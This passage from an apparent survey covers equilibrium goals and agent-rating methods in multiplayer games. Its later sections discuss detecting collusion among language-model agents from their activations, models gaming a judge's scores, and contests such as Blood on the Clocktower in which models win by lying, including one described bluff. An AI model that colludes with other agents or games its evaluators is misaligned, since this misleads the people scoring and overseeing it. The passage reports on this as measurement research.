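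*Synchronous vs. asynchronous coalitions in multiplayer games, with applications to guts poker* (Buck, Babyak and colleagues, 2024) compares coordinated opponents with independent ones. Coordinated opponents can randomise together, for example by following the same hidden coin flip. Independent opponents can agree on their probabilities, but each must randomise alone.

One of their games is the voting game with the stakes doubled, so the odd one out gives one point to each of the other two players. Two coordinated opponents can make the third player lose one point on average by flipping a shared coin to choose the same number.

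Independent opponents can't force a loss on a player who knows their probabilities. If both always pick 0, the player can also pick 0 and lose nothing. If both randomise evenly, they match each other only half the time, and the player breaks even. If each picks 0 three quarters of the time, the player gains a quarter of a point by picking 0. Without knowing the probabilities, the player can guarantee only −1. With two players, the best average payoff a player can guarantee always equals the lowest the opponent can hold them to, but here the two numbers are −1 and 0.

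| Three-player game | Most that coordinated opponents can force | Most that independent opponents can force |
|---|---|---|
| Two choices, odd one out pays | −1 | 0 |
| Two choices, odd one out wins | −1 | −1 |
| Three choices, odd one out pays | −4/3 | 0 |
| Three choices, odd one out wins | −2/3 | −1/2 |
| Guts poker | below 0 | 0 |

All five games have an equilibrium in which everyone uses the same strategy and averages zero. (In this version of guts poker, each player gets a hidden number and all decide at the same moment whether to hold or drop. The highest number among those who hold wins the pot, and the others who held must match it.)

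The second row shows why the maximin value can be useless as a score. If the two opponents choose different numbers, the player always matches one of them and loses a point, which is the most it can lose in a round. Every strategy therefore has the same worst case, so a benchmark based on the worst case would give every program the same score.

Assuming that opponents act independently is less pessimistic than assuming they coordinate, but it makes the value much harder to compute. Hansen and colleagues show that even approximating it closely is NP-hard with three players. The value can also be an irrational number. In one of their games, player 1 scores a point by correctly naming one of three events: both opponents chose their first action, player 2 chose the second, or player 3 chose the second. Coordinated opponents can make exactly one event happen each time, with all three equally likely,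 which limits player 1 to an average of 1/3. Independent opponents do best by each choosing their first action with probability (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618, which lets player 1 average about 0.382.

### Following a mediator

Self-play with low regret leads to a coarse correlated equilibrium. In this equilibrium, a mediator privately recommends an action to each player, and no player gains by deciding in advance to ignore the recommendation. A correlated equilibrium also requires that no player gains by disobeying after seeing their recommendation.

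*Co-opetition Equilibrium in Adversarial Team Games with Heterogeneous Utilities* (Zhang, 2025) uses the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other. The table gives the first driver's payoff, then the second's.

| | Driver 2 swerves | Driver 2 goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Driver 1 swerves | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| Driver 1 goes straight | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

Suppose that half the time the mediator tells both drivers to swerve, and otherwise it tells one of them, chosen at random, to go straight and the other to swerve. A driver told to swerve knows there is a two-thirds chance that the other will swerve too. Swerving and going straight then both earn 14/3 on average, so the driver has no reason to disobey. A driver told to go straight knows that the other will swerve, so obeying is best. Together the drivers average 10.5 points, compared with at most 9.33 in any Nash equilibrium.

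Correlated equilibria are also easier to compute than Nash equilibria. The unknowns are the probabilities of the joint outcomes, and the conditions are linear because they don't multiply separate players' probabilities together. For a game written out as a table, a linear program can find a correlated equilibrium, including one with the highest total payoff.

The guarantee disappears if someone stops listening. If driver 2 always goes straight while driver 1 keeps following the mediator, driver 2 still averages 5.25, the same as before, but driver 1 falls from 5.25 to 1.5. Zhang makes this point with a three-player version in which the player who stops listening is an adversary. (The paper gives 4.25 as the payoff before the fall, but its payoff table implies 5.25.)

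Zhang therefore proposes a mediator that serves only the players on one side, while their adversary independently chooses a best response. This fits competitive games better but loses much of the computational advantage, because finding such an equilibrium is PPAD-complete and finding the best one for the mediated side is NP-hard.

A mediator doesn't solve the equilibrium selection problem either. Ge and colleagues note that every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium, so in the voting game a program must still guess whether the others have settled on 0 or 1. Correlated equilibrium makes sense as a goal when every player will receive the same signal after training, as with a traffic light, or when one developer supplies all the agents and can give them a shared random number. A program playing with strangers has no such signal or shared number.

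### Treating some players as a team

Two poker players who secretly split their winnings are a team facing everyone else. *Team-Maxmin Equilibria* (von Stengel and Koller, 1997) introduced a goal for a team with one shared payoff and a single opponent. Each member randomises independently, and together they choose the strategies that give the team the best guaranteed result.

This is also the best Nash equilibrium for the team. Its value is unique, which *Algorithms and Complexity for Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Games* (2023) calls a remedy for the equilibrium selection problem. But computing the equilibrium amounts to finding what independent opponents can force on a lone player, the NP-hard problem from above. *Team-maxmin equilibrium* (2016) adds that the solution may need irrational probabilities even with two teammates.

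The result depends on how the teammates can coordinate. *Computational Results for Extensive-Form Adversarial Team Games* (2017) distinguishes agreeing on a plan before play from communicating during play, and the lecture notes *15-888 Computational Game Solving* (2021) compare both with no communication.

| Coordination | Colluding poker players | Team's payoff | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | each randomises alone | lowest | very hard |
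| Before play | agree on a secret plan | higher | sometimes hard |
| During play | also tell each other their cards | highest | polynomial time |

Cheating is most effective when players share all their information, and this is also the easiest case to compute, because those players act as a single player and the game becomes an ordinary two-player zero-sum game.

*Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (Carminati, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a three-player game to show how much a secret plan can help a team. Players 1 and 2 form a team against player 3. Player 1 privately sees a random bit, 0 or 1, and then announces a bit to everyone. Players 2 and 3 each guess the bit that player 1 saw. The team wins a point if player 2 is right and player 3 is wrong, and otherwise loses one.

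Without a plan, anything player 1 reveals to player 2 also reaches player 3, and the team can guarantee only −1/2. Suppose the teammates secretly flip a coin beforehand. If it lands heads, player 1 tells the truth and player 2 believes it. If it lands tails, player 1 lies and player 2 guesses the opposite. Player 2 is then always right, while player 3 learns nothing and is wrong half the time, so the team breaks even.

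To compute the best secret plan, Carminati and colleagues imagine a coordinator at the table who sees no private cards. Before each teammate's turn, the coordinator names an action for every card the teammate might hold. The teammate follows the instruction for the actual card, and the coordinator rules out the cards that would have led to a different action. In practice there is no coordinator, so the colluders choose all the instructions before play and each keeps track of them.

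The coordinator never forgets, so CFR can solve the resulting two-player game. But that game can be enormous because the coordinator can give so many combinations of instructions. The researchers therefore merge situations in which the coordinator considers the same positions possible. The table compares their method with an older one that builds a collection of team plans step by step. Both times are for a team of two against the player in the last seat.

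| Three-player game | Positions | In the coordinator's game | After merging | New method | Older method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn, 8 cards | 8,401 | 618 million | 1.8 million | 98 seconds | 0.3 seconds |
| Kuhn, 12 cards | 33,001 | – | – | out of memory | 1.4 seconds |
| Leduc, 5 ranks, 3 suits | 98,606 | 1.8 billion | 0.9 million | 21 seconds | 28 minutes |
| Leduc, 2 ranks, 3 suits, 5 bets per round | 1.3 million | 178 million | 2.9 million | 43 seconds | over 6 hours |

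The amount of computation the new method needs depends mainly on how much the teammates don't know about each other's hands. It fails on twelve-card Kuhn, which is a small game, but succeeds on the last Leduc game, which is 39 times larger but has only two ranks to keep track of.

In the same study, the third player in ordinary three-player Kuhn poker still wins about 0.042 chips per hand when the first two collude by planning in advance. That is about 1/24 of a chip, the lowest payoff that player gets in the family of equilibria described earlier, so the third player gives up very little by preparing for the worst in this game. The colluders do much better in Leduc with two ranks and three suits, where they win 0.52 of the study's payoff units per hand with up to two bets per round and 0.95 with up to five.

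Even testing a finished program against colluders can be difficult. Once the program's strategy is fixed, the colluders need no shared randomness, because some deterministic plan does at least as much damage as any randomized one. But finding that plan is NP-hard if the colluders can't see each other's cards.

The problem is even harder with two teams. Carminati and colleagues prove that when both teams have secret plans, it belongs to a class that is probably harder than NP. Accepting any Nash equilibrium instead of seeking the best result doesn't make the problem easy either. *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* proves that finding one is PPAD-complete even with two independent players on each side, as in bridge. The proof starts with a construction that needs three interacting players on one side, then replaces it with one that needs only two.

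This assumes that we know who is on which team and that teammates share their payoffs. In chicken, the drivers have the highest total if both swerve, so a true team would do that. Drivers who keep their own points would each rather go straight while the other swerves, and if both go straight, they get nothing. Poker players who cooperate but keep separate winnings may betray each other in the same way. In a game like Diplomacy, where alliances change during play, any fixed division into teams would be wrong for part of the game.

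### Winning an equal share

Ge and colleagues propose a more modest goal for symmetric games, which is to earn at least an equal share of the total payoff. If *n* players share a total of *C*, a program should average at least *C*/*n*, which means breaking even in a zero-sum game. A game is symmetric if every player has the same actions and payoffs depend on the players' choices, not on who makes them. Randomly assigning seats makes any game symmetric, so the goal also applies to poker and Mahjong.

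The researchers prove that no program can always achieve this unless two conditions hold. First, all opponents must use the same strategy. In the game where the odd one out wins, for example, two opponents who always choose different numbers make the third player lose every round. Second, opponents must change slowly enough for the program to learn what they are doing. Otherwise, two opponents in the voting game could use identical strategies and still always pick the number that the program is less likely to choose.

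If both conditions hold, an equal share is always possible. By symmetry, a player who copies the opponents' common strategy *y* averages zero, so the best response must earn at least zero:

$$\max_{x_1} u_1(x_1,y,\dots,y)\;\ge\; u_1(y,y,\dots,y)=0$$

Opponents rarely use identical strategies, but drawing them at random from a large pool can have nearly the same effect. If a website draws a program's *n* − 1 opponents at random from *N* players, and payoffs lie between −1 and 1, the program's expected payoff is within 2(*n* − 2)²/*N* of what it would earn against opponents who all used the pool's average strategy. This limit is 0.0032 for six-player poker with 10,000 users. For a pool as small as the 13 professionals who faced Pluribus, the limit is above 2, which is uninformative because payoffs in this range can't differ by more than 2.

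The best way to learn depends on how quickly the opponents change. Against a fixed strategy, Ge and colleagues use Hedge, a standard method that makes an action exponentially more likely as its total past payoff grows. Its possible shortfall is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of games, so playing four times as many games cuts it by about half.

For opponents who change slowly, the researchers use a version that adapts to recent games. Its shortfall, compared with the best response in every game, grows roughly with (*V*/*T*)<sup>1/3</sup>, where *V* is the total change in the program's payoffs caused by the opponents over *T* games.

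If opponents change a little faster, copying what one of them did in the previous game can work better. This falls short of an equal share by at most (*V* + 1)/*T* on average. With *V* = 10 over 1,000 games, that is 0.011, while (*V*/*T*)<sup>1/3</sup> is about 0.22. But copying is designed only to break even, whereas the adaptive method is also designed to profit from opponents' mistakes. No algorithm can do much better than these limits in the worst case.

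Ge and colleagues compared Hedge with simplified versions of the self-play used in earlier poker, Mahjong and Diplomacy programs. In the voting game, both opponents picked 0 with probability 0.49 and 1 with probability 0.51. Hedge always learned to pick 1, which wins about a hundredth of a point per game. In 42% to 52% of runs, the self-play methods settled on 0, which loses about as much. They did so even when they started from the opponents' strategy or were penalized for moving away from it.

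The other experiment had 30 players and three actions. If more than a fifth of the players choose A, B is the best action and C the worst. Otherwise, C is the best and A the worst. The opponents chose A about 40% of the time and B about 60%. Hedge learned to play B and won one point per game.

Every self-play method ended up playing C and lost 12.67 points per game. In self-play, B beats A, so all the copies stop playing A, and C then becomes the best action. The real opponents never stopped playing A, so the programs had learned the best action against the copies they trained with, not against the opponents they faced.

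These are worst cases that the researchers designed, so they don't show how often self-play fails in ordinary games. The self-play versions also left out the search that the real programs use, while Hedge had direct access to the opponents' strategy. A poker program would have to infer that strategy from the hands it plays, often without seeing the opponents' cards. Hedge also provides no protection against opponents who respond to it, and in both games, opponents trained to attack its final strategy could easily exploit it.

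An equal share is also a low standard against weak opponents. In the three-player Kuhn tournaments, several student programs won far more than an equal share because a few others played very badly.

### Which goal suits which game?

| Goal | What it guarantees | Computation | Where it fails | Suitable games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin value against everyone | a minimum payoff, whatever the others do | easy for games written as tables; hard if the opponents have separate hidden cards | may rate all strategies the same | games where others may attack together and a good defence exists |
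| Correlated or coarse correlated equilibrium | no gain from ignoring the mediator while the others follow it | easy for games written as tables | no guarantee without the shared signal | games where all agents receive the same signal |
| Team equilibrium | the best worst-case result for the team | NP-hard, unless teammates share all their information | teams that change, or members with separate payoffs | bridge, and poker with suspected colluders |
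| Equal share | an average of at least *C*/*n* | simple learning methods if there are few strategies | small pools, fast-changing opponents or collusion | symmetric games with a large, stable pool of players |

The same game can call for different goals in different settings. On a large poker site with honest players, an equal share is a sensible minimum. At a single table where two players might be working together, the maximin value or a team equilibrium is more relevant. A program can do well by one of these standards and badly by another. In the voting game, a program that picks 0 because most people do can win more than its share, but its worst case is twice as bad as a coin-flipping program's.

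## How should agents be scored when a game has many seats?

Researchers score agents either by calculating how much each player could gain by changing strategy or by running matches between agents. Both are harder with more seats, because an agent's possible gains and match results depend on all the other players.

### Three summaries of the same gains

A strategy profile in a three-player game can be scored from each player's best-response gain, which is the most that player could gain by changing strategy alone. NashConv adds the three gains, some studies report their average, and the Nash gap is the largest one.

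| Gains of the three players | NashConv | Average | Nash gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3, 0, 0 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The two profiles have the same NashConv and the same average, but the first has three times the Nash gap of the second. Within one game, NashConv and the average always rank profiles the same way, because NashConv is the average multiplied by the number of players. Across games with different numbers of players, the rankings can differ. If every player can gain 0.1, NashConv is 0.2 with two players and 0.6 with six, but the average is 0.1 in both.

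The Nash gap is suited to showing that no player has much to gain by deviating. But it measures only the largest gain, so it cannot distinguish gains of (0.3, 0, 0) from (0.3, 0.3, 0.3). NashConv adds the players' gains together, which can hide an increase in the largest one. In Li and Huang's example of an unused gain, the Nash gap doubles from 1 to 2, but NashConv stays at 2 because the other player's gain falls to zero.

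The names also cause confusion. Ganzfried calls the Nash gap "exploitability", which often means the average gain in two-player zero-sum games. Publishing each player's gain would avoid the problem, because readers could then calculate all three measures.

All three count only changes by one player at a time, so they are zero even in the dangerous equilibrium of the Offense-Defense game.

These measures also describe a whole profile rather than a single agent. In the voting game, a player who always picks 0 has a gain of zero if the other two pick 0, but a gain of one point if they both pick 1. In a two-player zero-sum game, we can score a strategy on its own by subtracting its worst-case payoff from the value of the game. A three-player game may have no single value to subtract from. A study can report a small Nash gap for the profile its training method produced, but benchmark organisers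 can only give a single submitted agent such a score after they choose strategies for the other seats.

### A million line-ups for ten agents

Scoring agents by matches avoids computing best responses, but the organisers must decide which agents play together. A line-up assigns an agent to each seat. If copies of an agent may play together, *m* agents and *n* seats give *m*<sup>*n*</sup> line-ups.

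| Ten agents | 2 seats | 3 seats | 6 seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line-ups, copies allowed | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Line-ups, no copies | 90 | 720 | 151,200 |
| Groups, no copies, any seating order | 45 | 120 | 210 |

The last row looks manageable, but each group of six agents can sit in 720 different orders.

Placing one copy of an agent among copies of another, as Bakhtin and colleagues did in Diplomacy, reduces the number of combinations to test. Ten agents need only 90, however many seats there are. But no game includes three different agents, so the results may not predict what happens in games that do.

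### How the field changes the ranking

In an invented three-player poker game, A and B always play, and either C or D takes the third seat. A bluffs often, while B bets only with strong cards. C folds to most bets, and D calls nearly all of them. The table shows their average winnings.

| Third player | A wins | B wins | Third player wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| D | 1 | 4 | −5 |

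A scores higher than B when C plays, because C folds to A's bluffs. B scores higher than A when D plays, because D pays to see B's strong cards. If C and D play equally often, A and B tie at 1.5. Entering a second copy of C or D breaks the tie, even though A and B play as before. If all three entries play equally often, B leads by 2.33 to 1.33 with a second copy of D, and A leads by 1.67 to 0.67 with a second copy of C.

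In a game with three or more players, one player's mistake can decide which of the others wins the match. With two players, a mistake can only help the one opponent. Suppose A is two chips ahead of B before the last hand, and D makes a reckless bet that loses five chips to the player on its left. If B sits there, B wins the match. A score that counts only match wins would credit B for D's mistake.

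### Luck of the seats and the cards

Changing the seating order reduces this kind of luck. Moving everyone one place around the table isn't enough, because the same agent stays on D's left. Three agents have only six seating orders, so organisers can use them all. With six agents, random seating is more practical.

Duplicate deals, in which agents replay the same cards in different seats, also cancel some of the luck. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026), which compares language models in ten games, reuses a match's random seed in this way. Accounting for this pairing shrank the margins of error by about 12% in a bargaining game and 10% in poker, the same improvement as playing about 28% and 23% more matches, respectively.

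A full duplicate replays each deal with the players in every seating order, which takes six matches with three players, as in the three-player Kuhn tournaments, and 720 with six. AIVAT, the luck correction used for Pluribus, doesn't need repeated deals. But neither method removes the other players' influence on an agent's score, because D is just as careless in every seat and with every hand.

### Detecting collusion

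Two agents may also help each other secretly, which would make their scores misleading.

One possible sign of collusion is that the opponents' actions are related. *Information theoretic approach to detect collusion in multi-agent games* (Bonjour, Aggarwal and Bhargava, 2022) uses mutual information, which measures how much one player's action reveals about another's. In the voting game, two opponents who follow the same coin flip have one bit of mutual information per round, while two who flip separate coins have none. The measure detected varying degrees of collusion in repeated rock-paper-scissors, and the paper also extends it to poker.

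Mutual information can miss simple agreements. If two opponents agree always to pick 0, their choices have no mutual information because they never vary, yet the pair wins a point from the third player whenever that player picks 1. Mutual information can also be positive when no one is colluding, since honest poker players respond to the same bets.

In *Automating Collusion Detection in Sequential Games*, Mazrooei, Archibald and Bowling (2013) measure the effect of collusion rather than assuming any particular pattern of behaviour. Their "collusion table" records the advantage that colluders gain, and they showed that it works in poker. However, an advantage doesn't prove intent. In three-player Kuhn poker, for example, the second player can move chips from the first player to the third just by bluffing more often.

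When the agents are language models, researchers can examine their activations, the numbers a neural network computes internally. *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (2026) presents a method that looks for concepts that two agents share but the other agents don't. It needs no labelled examples of collusion. On one set of tests with four models, it kept 85% of the above-chance performance of detectors trained on such examples. It can separate a colluding pair from the other agents, but it can't tell which of the two groups is colluding. It also requires all agents to be copies of the same model in the same role, so it wouldn't work in a tournament between different models.

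### Elo and Bradley-Terry ratings

After the matches, the organisers must turn the results into a ranking. The Elo system, which began in chess, gives each agent *i* a rating *R*<sub>*i*</sub> and predicts that *i* beats *j* with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-(R_i-R_j)/400}}$$

In Elo, a rating lead of 100 points means a 64% chance of winning, and a lead of 400 means 91%. Elo adjusts the ratings after each result. A Bradley-Terry model uses an equivalent formula but fits the ratings to all the results at once.

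The formula covers only two agents, so a match with more seats has to be split into pairs. If A finishes ahead of B, and B ahead of C, A gets two wins and B gets one. A seven-player game of Diplomacy becomes 21 separate results.

One rating per agent cannot represent a cycle like the one in rock-paper-scissors. Copies of one agent can also distort the ratings of others. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time, and A beats C 90% of the time. If each pair plays equally often, the best-fitting ratings predict that A beats C 78% of the time. With ten copies of B, the prediction falls to about 63%, because most of the results come from close matches against B.

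Elo can still be useful despite these problems. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (Lanctot, 2026) compared ways of ranking agents from limited data and found that Elo reliably reduced ranking errors in practice.

### Treating each match as a vote

A match with many seats produces a finishing order of agents, which resembles a ballot that ranks candidates. Lanctot and colleagues therefore use voting rules to rank the agents across matches.

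| Number of matches | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 1 | A | C | B |
| 2 | C | A | B |
| 1 | B | C | A |

C finishes ahead of A in three of the five matches and ahead of B in three. This makes C the Condorcet winner, an agent that beats each of the others in a majority of matches. But Elo gives A and C the same rating because each wins six of its ten pairwise comparisons. A beats B four times and C twice.

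Voting rules treat these results in different ways:

- **Borda** awards points for each finishing position and also ties A with C.
- **Copeland** scores agents by how many rivals they beat by a majority, so C comes first.
- **Kemeny-Young** chooses the ranking that contradicts the fewest pairwise results. Here that is C, A, B, which contradicts five.
- **Maximal lotteries** use a linear program to find a random choice of agent that no other random choice beats by a majority. Here it always chooses C, but in a cycle several agents share the probability.

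Kemeny-Young is impractical with many agents, since even 16 agents can be ranked in about 21 trillion ways. Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents*, approximate it with ratings. Whenever an agent with rating *θ*<sub>*a*</sub> finishes ahead of one with rating *θ*<sub>*b*</sub>, the method adds a penalty of

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{(\theta_a-\theta_b)/\tau}}$$

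where *τ* controls how sharply the penalty changes. The penalty is close to 0 if the ratings clearly agree with the result and close to 1 if they clearly contradict it. Minimising the total therefore roughly minimises the number of contradicted results. In a Bradley-Terry fit, the penalty for a surprising result has no upper limit, so a few upsets can have a large effect. The researchers prove that their method always gives the top rating to a Condorcet winner if there is one.

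Both studies used 31,049 human games of Diplomacy, in which 52,958 people played only about four games each on average. Each study ranked the players using some of the games and checked how well the ranking predicted the finishing orders in the rest. In the 2023 study, Copeland and a rule that rewards finishing in the top two or three both had significantly lower error than Elo, while Borda had higher error. Copeland uses the same 21 pairwise results per game as Elo, so splitting games into pairs cannot fully explain Elo's errors. The 2024 method had lower error than both Elo and the earlier voting rules.

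Votes record the order of finish but not the margin. In poker, an agent that usually wins one chip but occasionally loses a hundred could therefore rank first while losing chips overall.

### Rating agents by simulated evolution

*α-Rank* (Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2019) scores whole line-ups instead of pairs. In its model, each seat has a population of players who all use the same agent. Occasionally, one player tries a different agent. If the new agent does better than the old one against the agents in the other seats, it is likely to spread until the whole population uses it. The method calculates how often each line-up would occur in the long run, and an agent's score is the share of the time that players use it.

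In a population of *m* players, a new agent that earns Δ more than the old one takes over with probability

$$\frac{1-e^{-\alpha\Delta}}{1-e^{-m\alpha\Delta}}$$

where *α* controls how strongly payoffs affect the outcome. With *m* = 50 and *α* = 0.1, an agent that earns one point more takes over 9.6% of the time, and one that earns a point less does so 0.07% of the time. An equally good agent takes over 2% of the time.

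Unlike a pairwise rating, α-Rank can account for agent A doing better than agent B when C is at the table but worse when D is. But it needs an average payoff for every line-up, and ten agents in six seats make a million line-ups. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* ranks 16 algorithms by α-Rank within each game, then treats each game's ranking as one vote and combines the votes using Soft Condorcet Optimization.

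### Ratings from an equilibrium between agents

Another approach uses a larger game in which each player picks an agent and receives whatever that agent wins. Nash averaging, which David Balduzzi and colleagues introduced in 2018, finds a Nash equilibrium of this larger game and rates each agent by its average payoff against that equilibrium. The method works only for two-player zero-sum games. With more players, equilibria are hard to compute, and different equilibria can give different ratings.

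Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Deviation Ratings*, avoid both problems by using a coarse correlated equilibrium. A mediator picks each line-up *a* with probability *σ*(*a*). The rating of agent *b* in seat *p* is how much that seat's player would gain by always using *b* instead of following the mediator:

$$r_p(b)=\sum_a \sigma(a)\,\big[u_p(b,a_{-p})-u_p(a)\big]$$

Many choices of *σ* give an equilibrium. The method selects the ratings in three steps.

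1. Choose *σ* to make the largest of these gains as small as possible.
2. Fix the ratings of the agents that prevent this largest gain from being any smaller.
3. Repeat the process for the remaining agents until every agent has a rating.

Each round requires one linear program. The resulting ratings are unique, and none is above zero because no player gains by leaving an equilibrium. Adding copies does not change the ratings, because a copy has the same gain as the original under every *σ* and adds no new payoffs for the mediator to use.

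To compare how the methods handle cycles and copies, suppose one agent always plays rock, one always plays paper and one always plays scissors, and then a second rock agent joins. Each pair plays equally often.

| Method | Three agents | With a second rock agent |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | equal ratings | paper is 92 points above each rock, scissors 92 below |
| Copeland | all tied | paper first, scissors last |
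| α-Rank | 1/3 each | paper 40%, scissors 20%, each rock 20% |
| Maximal lotteries | 1/3 each | paper 1/3, scissors 1/3, the two rocks share 1/3 |
| Nash averaging and deviation ratings | all 0 | all 0 |

(The α-Rank figures assume that payoffs matter so much that a worse agent never takes over.)

Whether copies of an agent should affect a ranking depends on the ranking's purpose. On an open leaderboard, a developer shouldn't be able to raise one agent's rank by entering many copies of an opponent it beats. But on a poker site where half the players call every bet, an agent's owner wants to know how well it does against those players, so the ranking should reflect how common they are.

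Deviation ratings also tend to produce ties. Marris and colleagues applied them to language models' results on 18 tasks, using a game in which two players choose models and a third chooses the task. Four models tied for first place. The researchers consider this reasonable because each was strong on different tasks, but the tie doesn't help someone who has to choose one model.

In another test, researchers repeatedly removed the lowest-rated quarter of a small population of random strategies and added new random ones. Selecting by deviation rating moved the population closer to equilibrium in both a zero-sum and a general-sum game, while selecting by average payoff did so only in the zero-sum game. This suggests that the choice of rating can affect which agents developers keep, although the test covered only two games.

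### A leaderboard built from pairs

*Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka and colleagues, November 2026) describes a leaderboard for language models run by Google DeepMind and Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions. The leaderboard covers 39 models and 147,015 matches. Eight of its ten games, including chess, poker and bargaining, are for two players. The other two, a word game similar to Codenames and a coin-collecting game, have four seats, but copies of one model fill both seats on each team, so no match has three models competing with each other.

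The researchers reduce every match to a win, draw or loss between two models. They then fit one Bradley-Terry model to all ten games, giving each game the same total weight. Gemini 4 Carbon came first with a rating of 424, followed by Gemini 4 Argon with 361 and Claude Fable 5.2 with 356.

To save money, a scheduler plans fewer matches between models whose order is already clear. It fits a separate Bradley-Terry model for each game and calculates the confidence that one model is stronger than another. Above 95% confidence, it starts cutting planned matches, keeping 78 out of 100 at 98% and 48 out of 100 at 99%.

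Playing every scheduled pair to its limit would have taken 384,200 matches and cost about $3.8 million. The scheduler avoided 61.7% of those matches and saved about $2.4 million. The researchers also replayed the method on an earlier chess tournament in which 18 models had played all 6,120 planned games. It used 1,462 of those games on average and put 98.9% of pairs in the same order as the full tournament, compared with 97.9% when the same number of games was spread evenly.

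The scheduler counted each team match as four results, one for every pair of opposing players, although the match had only one outcome. This inflated its confidence, so it stopped too early. In simulations of the word game, the mistake raised the error rate among pairs ordered with at least 95% confidence from 0.26% to 1.68%. The eight two-player games, which didn't have this problem, saved 61.9% of their matches. If the team games had used all their planned matches, the total saving would still have been 53.3%.

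The same problem would arise in games where more than two players compete individually. A six-player match gives 15 pairwise results. These are not identical, as they are in the team games, but they are not independent either. Treating them as 15 separate matches would again make the scheduler's estimates seem more certain than they are.

Splitting such matches into pairs would also discard the information about who else was playing. In the invented poker game, A finishes ahead of B when C plays and behind B when D plays. A pairwise record would show one win each, so A and B would look equally strong, even though the third player decided the order. The record would also omit how much D lost, which is where B's high score came from.

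Planning the matches would also be harder, because the 39 models form 741 pairs but about 3.3 million groups of six. The scheduler can skip many matches because its method is based on the assumption that each model has a single strength within a game, whoever the opponent is. Using it with six seats would also require assuming that the other four players don't affect which of two models finishes ahead. Plomecka and colleagues leave games with more than two parties to future work.

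## What do many-player contests between language models measure?

Other contests already put language models in many-player games and let them talk. Most use hidden-role games such as Werewolf, in which a few players secretly belong to an opposing side and the rest try to find them through discussion and votes. Equilibrium researchers rarely use these games as benchmarks. A move can be any sentence, so nobody can write out the game tree or compute a Nash gap.

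Organisers reply that the game still has a winner, and that winning doesn't depend on a judge's opinion. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026), which describes a contest platform run by Kaggle, argues that human and AI judges apply inconsistent standards and tend to favour long answers. A game also becomes harder as the opponents improve. *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar case for training, because a model that learns from a judge's scores may find ways to score higher without getting better at the task.

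### Blood on the Clocktower

Blood on the Clocktower is a more elaborate relative of Werewolf. Every player secretly joins a good or an evil team and gets a role with its own power. The evil players know each other, while the good players know only their own roles. The evil team's leader, the Demon, kills a player each night, and everyone votes each day on whom to execute. Good wins by executing the Demon, and evil wins by killing off the good team first. Good players have to doubt what they learn, because evil players lie and the rules can produce false information.

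The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel spent about $20,000 on a contest in this game, described in *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win* (Patel, 2026). Copies of one model made up the whole good team, and copies of another made up the whole evil team. After 386 games, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest Elo rating, about 430 points above Claude Opus 4.6, which came out seven months earlier. Patel puts Astra's win rate against the older model at about 92%. The Elo formula predicts the same rate for a 430-point gap, so Patel may have calculated the figure from the ratings instead of counting games between the two models.

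In one game, Astra's Demon pretended to be the Investigator, a good role that learns who might be evil. An evil teammate whose power didn't require it to stay alive suggested that the Demon accuse it. The good team executed the teammate, and a good player then used a power to confirm that the teammate had been evil. The Demon became the most trusted player, and evil won. The bluff needed an honest third player to back up the lie, which cannot happen in a two-player game. Patel chose the example because it was impressive, so it doesn't show how often models play this well.

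The two conspirators were also copies of the same model, so the contest measures how well a model cooperates with itself. The model may do worse with unfamiliar partners, as the DORA programs did in Diplomacy when they played with copies from another training run.

A single rating also does not show which side a model plays well. *El benchmark donde las IA mienten para ganar* (Blanco, 2026), an article about the contest, attributes OpenAI's advantage to the good role, where its models are more sceptical of isolated evidence. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were almost level when playing evil. The gap between the two companies therefore comes more from detecting lies than from telling them.

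Clocktower Radio, a separate contest with eight players per game, publishes win rates for each side. Two models play each match as a pair of games, swapping teams in between and starting from the same random seed. One version of the leaderboard had these two models at the top:

| Model | Rating | Wins as good | Wins as evil | Matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 1747 ± 105 | 76% | 74% | 34 |
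| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 1743 ± 101 | 88% | 58% | 26 |

The ratings are almost equal, but the second model did much better on the good team than on the evil team. Swapping teams controls well for the line-ups, but 26 or 34 matches are too few to rank models of similar strength. An objective result also depends on correct software. Clocktower Radio's *Changelog* records a bug, fixed in April 2026, that had made some games end incorrectly.

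### Many seats, two sides

Teammates in these games win or lose together, so a game with eight players has only two opposing interests. *Game Arena* calls Werewolf a general-sum game, while *One Model, All Roles* (2026) calls it a zero-sum competition between two teams. Which description is correct depends on whether players care about anything besides their team's victory, such as their own survival. Game Arena tells its models to put the team first, which makes its version zero-sum in practice.

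Werewolf has two sides, but it isn't a two-player game, because villagers don't know who their teammates are. Bridge partners cannot see each other's cards, but they at least know who their partner is. Villagers cannot pool their information without also telling the werewolves. Hidden-role games are therefore a good test of deception and of deciding whom to trust, but a weaker test of alliances, because no villager can profit by changing sides and whatever one side loses, the other gains.

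*Triadic Werewolf* (2026) adds a third side to the game Werewolf, a Jester who wants the other players to exile it. In ordinary Werewolf, a model can do well by voting against anyone who hesitates, without thinking about what the other players want. With a Jester in the game, a suspicious player may be a werewolf or someone trying to look like one. The study used ten seats and three models but only 60 games.

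### Werewolf with mixed teams

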